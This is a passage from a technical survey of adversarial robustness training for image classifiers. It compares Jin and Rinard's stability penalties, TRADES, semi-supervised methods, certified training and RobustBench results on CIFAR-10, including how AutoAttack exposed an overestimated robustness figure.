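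Stability with confidence υ can be the more relevant property when the disturbance is random, as sensor noise is. The distribution then has to match that disturbance. Uniform noise is a poor model of changes in lighting or camera angle, and a worse model of an attacker's changes, because an attacker chooses them deliberately.

Sampling is much more reliable when the model has few inputs. SobolBox, another VNN-COMP entry, samples points, searches further around the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these proofs are unsound. It still answered all 32 problems correctly in a set with two inputs and all 60 in a set with four, but it gave two incorrect answers in a set of 21 problems with five inputs.

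## Training for stability separately from accuracy

Proofs and attacks measure how stable a trained model is, whereas Jin and Rinard wanted to train models to be more stable. They relied on the classifier half of Proposition 4.1, training for accuracy and stability as separate goals and expecting robustness to result.

The usual approach, adversarial training, combines the two goals. For each training image x with label y, an attack searches N_ε(x) for the point x′ where the network's loss is largest, and the network then learns to give that point the label y. In other words, training minimises the average of

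max over x′ in N_ε(x) of loss(F(x′), y).

A network that predicts the same wrong class throughout N_ε(x) is perfectly stable but has a large loss here. Jin and Rinard's stability penalties don't depend on whether the predicted class is correct, so only the ordinary loss penalizes such mistakes.

The proposition applies to each input separately, while training improves averages, so the inputs a classifier gets right may not all be the ones on which it is stable. A classifier that is correct on 90% of images and stable on 60% may be robust on only 50%. But if both shares approach 100%, the robust share must too.

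### Penalising change without using labels

The method builds on manifold regularization, which Mikhail Belkin and co-authors introduced for training sets where only some examples have labels. It assumes that natural inputs lie on a surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This is plausible for images, because random pixels almost never form a photograph. The function pays a penalty for changing quickly along the surface, especially where natural inputs are common:

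∫ ‖∇_M f(x)‖² dP(x).

Here ∇_M f is the slope of f along the surface, and P is the distribution of natural inputs. Nobody knows either the surface or the distribution exactly, so in practice the penalty compares the N training examples with one another:

(1/N²) Σ W_ij (f(x_i) − f(x_j))².

The sum covers all pairs of examples and uses no labels. The weight W_ij is usually larger for pairs that are close together.

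In the first version of their paper, from March 2020, Jin and Rinard computed this sum within each small batch of training images. They set W_ij to 1 divided by the squared ℓ2 distance between the two images, so each term is the square of the average slope between them. The penalty partly works against accuracy, because a pair may include images whose scores should differ, such as a frog and a ship.

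Pairs of training images are also too far apart to reveal much about changes of 8/255. Even the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes differ by about 0.21 in ℓ∞, nearly seven times as much. Jin and Rinard therefore create nearby points. For each image x, they draw a random vector ρ in which each entry is ε or −ε, and evaluate the network at x + ρ and x − ρ, which are opposite corners of the ℓ∞ neighbourhood. They draw a new ρ each time training returns to the image.

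The revised version, from September 2020, penalises two differences between the corners. The first is the difference in the network's outputs. The second is the difference in its activation pattern, which is the list of ReLUs that are on and off. (In the first version, only the activation penalty used the corners.)

Counting the ReLUs that switch would give no useful gradient, because the count stays constant until it jumps. The activation penalty therefore uses a smooth substitute. If a neuron's input is z at one corner and z′ at the other, its contribution is

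|tanh(αz) − tanh(αz′)|,

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and α sets how steep it is. In the first version α was 8. A neuron that goes from −0.5 to 0.5 then contributes almost 2, the maximum, and one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 contributes less than 0.001. A neuron that goes from 0.05 to 0.15 contributes 0.45 although it never switches, because it is close to switching.

The output penalty discourages steepness, and the activation penalty discourages bends. If no ReLU switches anywhere in the neighbourhood, the network follows a single linear formula there, but that formula could still be very steep. With fewer switching ReLUs, a verification program also has fewer cases to check.

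The full objective is to minimise

(1/N) Σ loss(F(x_i), y_i) + γ_K‖F‖²_K + γ_I‖F‖²_I + γ_H‖H‖²_I.

The first term is the ordinary loss, the only term that uses labels. The second is the usual penalty on large weights. The third is the output penalty and the fourth is the activation penalty. The numbers γ_K, γ_I and γ_H set the balance between the terms. In the first version γ_I began at 10 and rose by 1 with each pass through the data, while γ_H began at 0.1 and rose by 0.01.

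This adds little computation, because each image needs only two extra evaluations of the network. The search in adversarial training typically multiplies the computation by 5 to 10. Jin and Rinard trained their first CIFAR-10 model in three hours on one graphics processor, and cite 80 hours for standard adversarial training.

### Why random corners are not enough

Stability depends on the worst point in the neighbourhood, but the penalties control an average over random points. Jin and Rinard acknowledge in the revised paper that a small average does not guarantee a small worst case.

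For a linear score with weights w, the output penalty can be small even when the worst-case change is large. The score differs by 2w·ρ between the corners. The square of this difference, averaged over all choices of ρ, is 4ε²(w₁² + … + w_d²), so the penalty limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights. The largest change in an ℓ∞ neighbourhood depends instead on their ℓ1 norm, which can be about 55 times larger for a CIFAR-10 image. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of 0.1, a random corner typically moves the score by 0.17, while the worst corner moves it by 9.6. Training would include that worst-case change only if it drew one particular pair of corners out of 2³⁰⁷¹.

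Comparing opposite corners can also miss a change that is the same in both directions. The function |t| equals ε at both corners, ε and −ε, so its output penalty at t = 0 is zero even though its value there is different. The activation penalty detects this change. For example, in a network that computes |t| as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), both ReLUs switch between the corners.

The first version of the paper argued that checking the corners of a box is enough to limit how much the activation pattern varies inside it, because if the patterns at a set of points differ in at most c places, the same limit holds for all points between them. This is true for c = 0, because if every corner has the same pattern, the first layer is linear across the whole box, so the second layer's inputs are too, and so on through the network.

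For larger c the claim is false. The neurons ReLU(t), ReLU(−t) and ReLU(|t| − 0.5), with the third computed from the first two, are a counterexample. Only the first two differ in whether they are active at t = −1 and t = 1, while all three differ at t = −0.1 and t = 1.

Even for c = 0, the argument would require far more corners than training can sample. A hundred passes through the data give 100 pairs for each image. All the points between these corners lie in a slice with at most 100 dimensions, while the full neighbourhood has 3,072.

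### From 70% to 1.35%

The first version reported that an 18-layer ResNet correctly classified 90.91% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and 70.08% under a PGD attack at ε = 8/255 with 200 steps and ten random starts. The best competitor in the paper's comparison, an adversarially trained network, reached 56.8%. Jin and Rinard took this as support for their thesis that separating stability from accuracy makes both easier to achieve.

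An independent test overturned the result. The documentation for *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists the network that Jin and Rinard released with the first version. The network's accuracy is 90.84% on unaltered images and 1.35% under AutoAttack, compared with a reported robust accuracy of 71.22%. RobustBench also lists 1.35%.

So AutoAttack found a successful change for about 98.5% of the images that the network had classified correctly. At most 10.5% of all test images can be stable, and the share is that high only if every image the network misclassified without an attack is stable. This does not contradict Proposition 4.1, because the network was accurate but not stable, and PGD had failed to find the instability.

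Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain how this can happen. PGD usually takes steps of a fixed size, and its results depend heavily on that size. It also usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true class. If this probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes 0 and the attack stops moving. Multiplying all the scores by a large number can cause this without changing any prediction. In one network they tested, almost every entry of the gradient was 0, and PGD became far more effective once they divided the scores by a constant.

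To avoid this, one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. For a correctly classified image, this loss is the negative of the margin, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. With scores of 4.1, 3.2 and −0.5, the loss is −0.9/4.6, or about −0.2, and it stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by ten.

The 1.35% figure does not show which weakness of PGD led Jin and Rinard to overestimate their network's robustness. Such overestimates were common. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the 49 non-random models in Croce and Hein's paper. It lowered the figure for standard adversarial training by only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

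The revised version of Jin and Rinard's paper reports much lower figures. The new CIFAR-10 model is 69.95% accurate on unaltered images, 40.54% under PGD and 36.90% under AutoAttack+, a version of AutoAttack that uses more computation and extra random starts. The method therefore produces some stability, but the model is less accurate and less robust than the 2018 network with standard adversarial training, which scores 87.14% on unaltered images and 44.04% under attack.

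A verification program proved a robust accuracy of 21.04% for a smaller model. Reaching any proven figure without adversarial examples is an achievement, but the revised paper's table lists higher certified figures for other methods. RobustBench includes a five-layer network from 2020 with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, although it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Attacks lower that network's robust accuracy to 32.64%, which is 0.40 percentage points above the proven figure.

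When Jin and Rinard tested parts of the method separately, the first version's batch penalty alone reached 22% accuracy under PGD, while the full method, which adds the activation penalty, reached 70.08%. PGD greatly overestimated the full model's robustness, so this gap is not good evidence that the activation penalty made the network more stable. Jin and Rinard also tried a simpler idea, replacing each training image with a random point from its neighbourhood, and found that it could make the network less robust.

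Casadio and colleagues got a similar result when they added two random points from each neighbourhood to their training data. Small networks trained this way resisted attacks less well than networks with ordinary training. An 18-layer network benefited, but less than it did from any penalty that used an attack to choose the points.

### TRADES: a separate term with a worst-case search

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and co-authors published in 2019, also has one term for accuracy and another for stability. Let p(x) be the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes at x. TRADES minimises the average of

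loss(F(x), y) + β × max over x′ in N_ε(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. β is the weight of the stability term.

The stability term compares the network's prediction at a nearby point with its prediction at x, as the definition of ε-stability does. Suppose the network gives an image 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", and the attack finds a nearby point where these become 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. This value is the same whether the image shows a cat or a dog, whereas the adversarial training loss at that point would be 0.51 for a cat and 0.92 for a dog.

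Unlike Jin and Rinard's method, TRADES uses PGD to search for the point where the change is largest. The search starts from a slightly shifted copy of x because the divergence is at its minimum at x, so its gradient there is 0.

The split follows from the same reasoning as Proposition 4.1. RobustBench lists TRADES at 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 53.08% under AutoAttack, at ε = 0.031, slightly below 8/255. The network therefore misclassifies 15.08% of the images without an attack and another 31.84% under AutoAttack.

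The TRADES paper reported 56.43% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack lowered that by only 3.35 points. TRADES training also used PGD to generate attacks, but the resulting stability largely held up against other attacks.

It is less clear that TRADES works because its loss has two terms. The first version of Jin and Rinard's paper cites a comparison in which training stopped early to avoid overfitting. Adversarial training reached 56.8% accuracy under PGD and TRADES reached 55.0%. Adversarial training was also more accurate on unaltered images. Under AutoAttack, an adversarially trained network of this kind scores 53.42%, almost the same as TRADES, though it is wider than the TRADES network. Searching for the worst point seems to matter more than the number of terms in the loss.

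### Learning stability from unlabelled images

A stability term needs only the network's own prediction at x, so it can use unlabelled images. This is a practical advantage of separating stability from accuracy, because unlabelled images are far easier to collect than labelled ones. Manifold regularization was also motivated by the use of unlabelled data.

Two papers from 2019 applied the idea to CIFAR-10. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Yair Carmon and co-authors trained an ordinary network on the labelled images and used it to label about 500,000 others. They then trained a new network on both sets with a loss like that of TRADES. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* combined such labels with a penalty on changes from the network's own current prediction.

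RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 59.53% for the first method and 56.03% for the second, compared with 53.08% for TRADES. The first method also classifies 89.69% of unaltered images correctly, almost five points more than TRADES, so the extra images improved accuracy as well as stability.

On the unlabelled images, these methods train the new network both to be stable and to predict the class that the first network guessed. When the guess is wrong, the new network is trained to predict the wrong class stably, which lowers accuracy without harming ε-stability. The methods therefore depend on a first network that is usually right.

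### Training for a stronger property

Casadio and colleagues compared several training targets, including the pointwise Lipschitz bound. For each target, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss whenever PGD found a point that violated the chosen property. They then used Marabou to check 200 test images from each dataset, at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞. They kept the networks to one hidden layer of 30 neurons to make verification feasible.

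The table gives the share of images at which Marabou proved each property. The clothing images come from the Fashion-MNIST dataset.

| Property penalised in training | ε-δ stable, clothing | ε-δ stable, traffic signs | ε-robust, clothing | ε-robust, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| High score for the true class | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| ε-δ stability | 65.8% | 24.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
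| Pointwise Lipschitz bound | 100% | 97.0% | 34.0% | 4.5% |

Training for the Lipschitz bound produced more ε-δ stability than training for ε-δ stability itself. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property than the one to be verified works best.

However, the experiment does not separate the effect of the Lipschitz penalty's form from that of its strictness. The stability penalty allowed the output to change by δ = 10. The Lipschitz penalty used L = 10, so it allowed a change of only 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the edge of the neighbourhood, 0.1 away from x, and even less closer to x. Its target was therefore at least ten times stricter than the one Marabou checked. Training for ε-δ stability with δ = 1 might have worked just as well. The advice to train for a stricter target than you need to prove still stands, because a network that only just meets a target under PGD may miss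 it at points PGD does not find.

The two right-hand columns show that a stable output can do little to guarantee a stable class. A tolerance of 10 guarantees the class only if the margin is above 20, and the scores can range only from −100 to 100. The network trained for the Lipschitz bound was ε-δ stable at every clothing image, but Marabou proved it ε-robust at only 34%. Misclassification cannot explain most of this gap, because a larger network trained the same way classified 86.6% of the clothing images correctly. For traffic signs, accuracy was 93.1%, but the network was provably ε-robust at only 4.5% of the images.

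Casadio and colleagues compare the output with the network's own prediction because a comparison with the true label mixes accuracy into the stability penalty. Their measurements suggest that separating the two sacrifices little accuracy. With the stability penalty, accuracy stayed at 88.2% for clothing and rose from 92.4% to 93.3% for traffic signs. With adversarial training, it fell to 85.1% for clothing and 83.5% for traffic signs. But the stability penalty also gave less protection against attacks than adversarial training did.

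They also argue that ε-δ stability is a better goal than keeping the class fixed when an image is ambiguous. Suppose a network gives a scrawled digit a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, the class flips although the output has barely moved. If the change raises it to 91%, the class stays the same although the network has become far more confident for no good reason. ε-δ stability limits how much the output can change, so it allows the first change and prevents the second. This goal is sensible when people or other programs use the probabilities, but if a system acts only on the class, only the first change matters.

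### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is now 73.71%, measured under AutoAttack and listed on RobustBench. The same network reaches 93.68% on unaltered images. Its training data included 300 million images generated by diffusion models.

Bunzel's comparison gives a higher figure, 75.28%, for a model that adds the MeanSparse operation to an adversarially trained network. RobustBench lists the same AutoAttack result, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse has since lowered it to 73.10%. Jin and Rinard's first model had a similar but larger drop.

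Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, train a classifier on images generated by a diffusion model and also use the diffusion model's internal representations. An extra training term encourages the classifier's representation of an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's representation of the original image with a little noise added. This is similar to a stability penalty, but the reference representation comes from another model, which also receives the true class. With a vision transformer and 50 million generated images, the extra term raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% and ordinary accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13%.

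The table divides the test images into those a model classifies correctly even under attack, those it gets right only without an attack, and those it gets wrong from the start:

| Model | Correct under attack | Correct but unstable | Wrong from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Rinard, first version | 1.35% | 89.49% | 9.16% |
| Jin and Rinard, revised version | 36.90% | 33.05% | 30.05% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 44.04% | 43.10% | 12.86% |
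| TRADES (2019) | 53.08% | 31.84% | 15.08% |
| Carmon and co-authors (2019) | 59.53% | 30.16% | 10.31% |
| Huang and colleagues (2026) | 72.03% | 23.10% | 4.87% |
| Leading network on RobustBench | 73.71% | 19.97% | 6.32% |

Since TRADES, both kinds of failure have become rarer, but instability is still the larger problem. It also depends strongly on ε. When ε is 2/255 instead of 8/255, the network from Huang and colleagues is correct under attack on 91.74% of the images and correct but unstable on only 3.39%.

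Further progress by the same route seems likely to require far more computation. Brau and colleagues note that training the leading network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The scaling law from the study that produced the network predicts a plateau at about 90%. Reaching that plateau would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

Many of the leading methods separate accuracy from stability by using the TRADES loss. According to Huang and colleagues, this includes the work behind the top RobustBench entry. Jin and Rinard's idea of giving stability its own term, measured from the model's own prediction, is therefore common practice, although TRADES used it first. Jin and Rinard also hoped to replace the search for worst-case points with random sampling, but the leading methods still run PGD throughout training. Huang and colleagues use ten steps for each CIFAR-10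 image. A separate stability term needs no labels, but the leading methods rely less on this advantage because a diffusion model can generate images of a chosen class, which come with labels.

Networks with a known Lipschitz constant usually combine the two goals. Brau and colleagues describe a common loss for ℓ2 certificates,

max(0, √2·L·ε − M),

where M is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the loss is 0 once M exceeds about 0.71. A correct prediction with M = 0.9 has no loss, and one with M = 0.3 has a loss of 0.41. A wrong prediction with M = −0.9 has a loss of 1.61, even if its lead over every other class is large enough to certify it as stable at the same radius.
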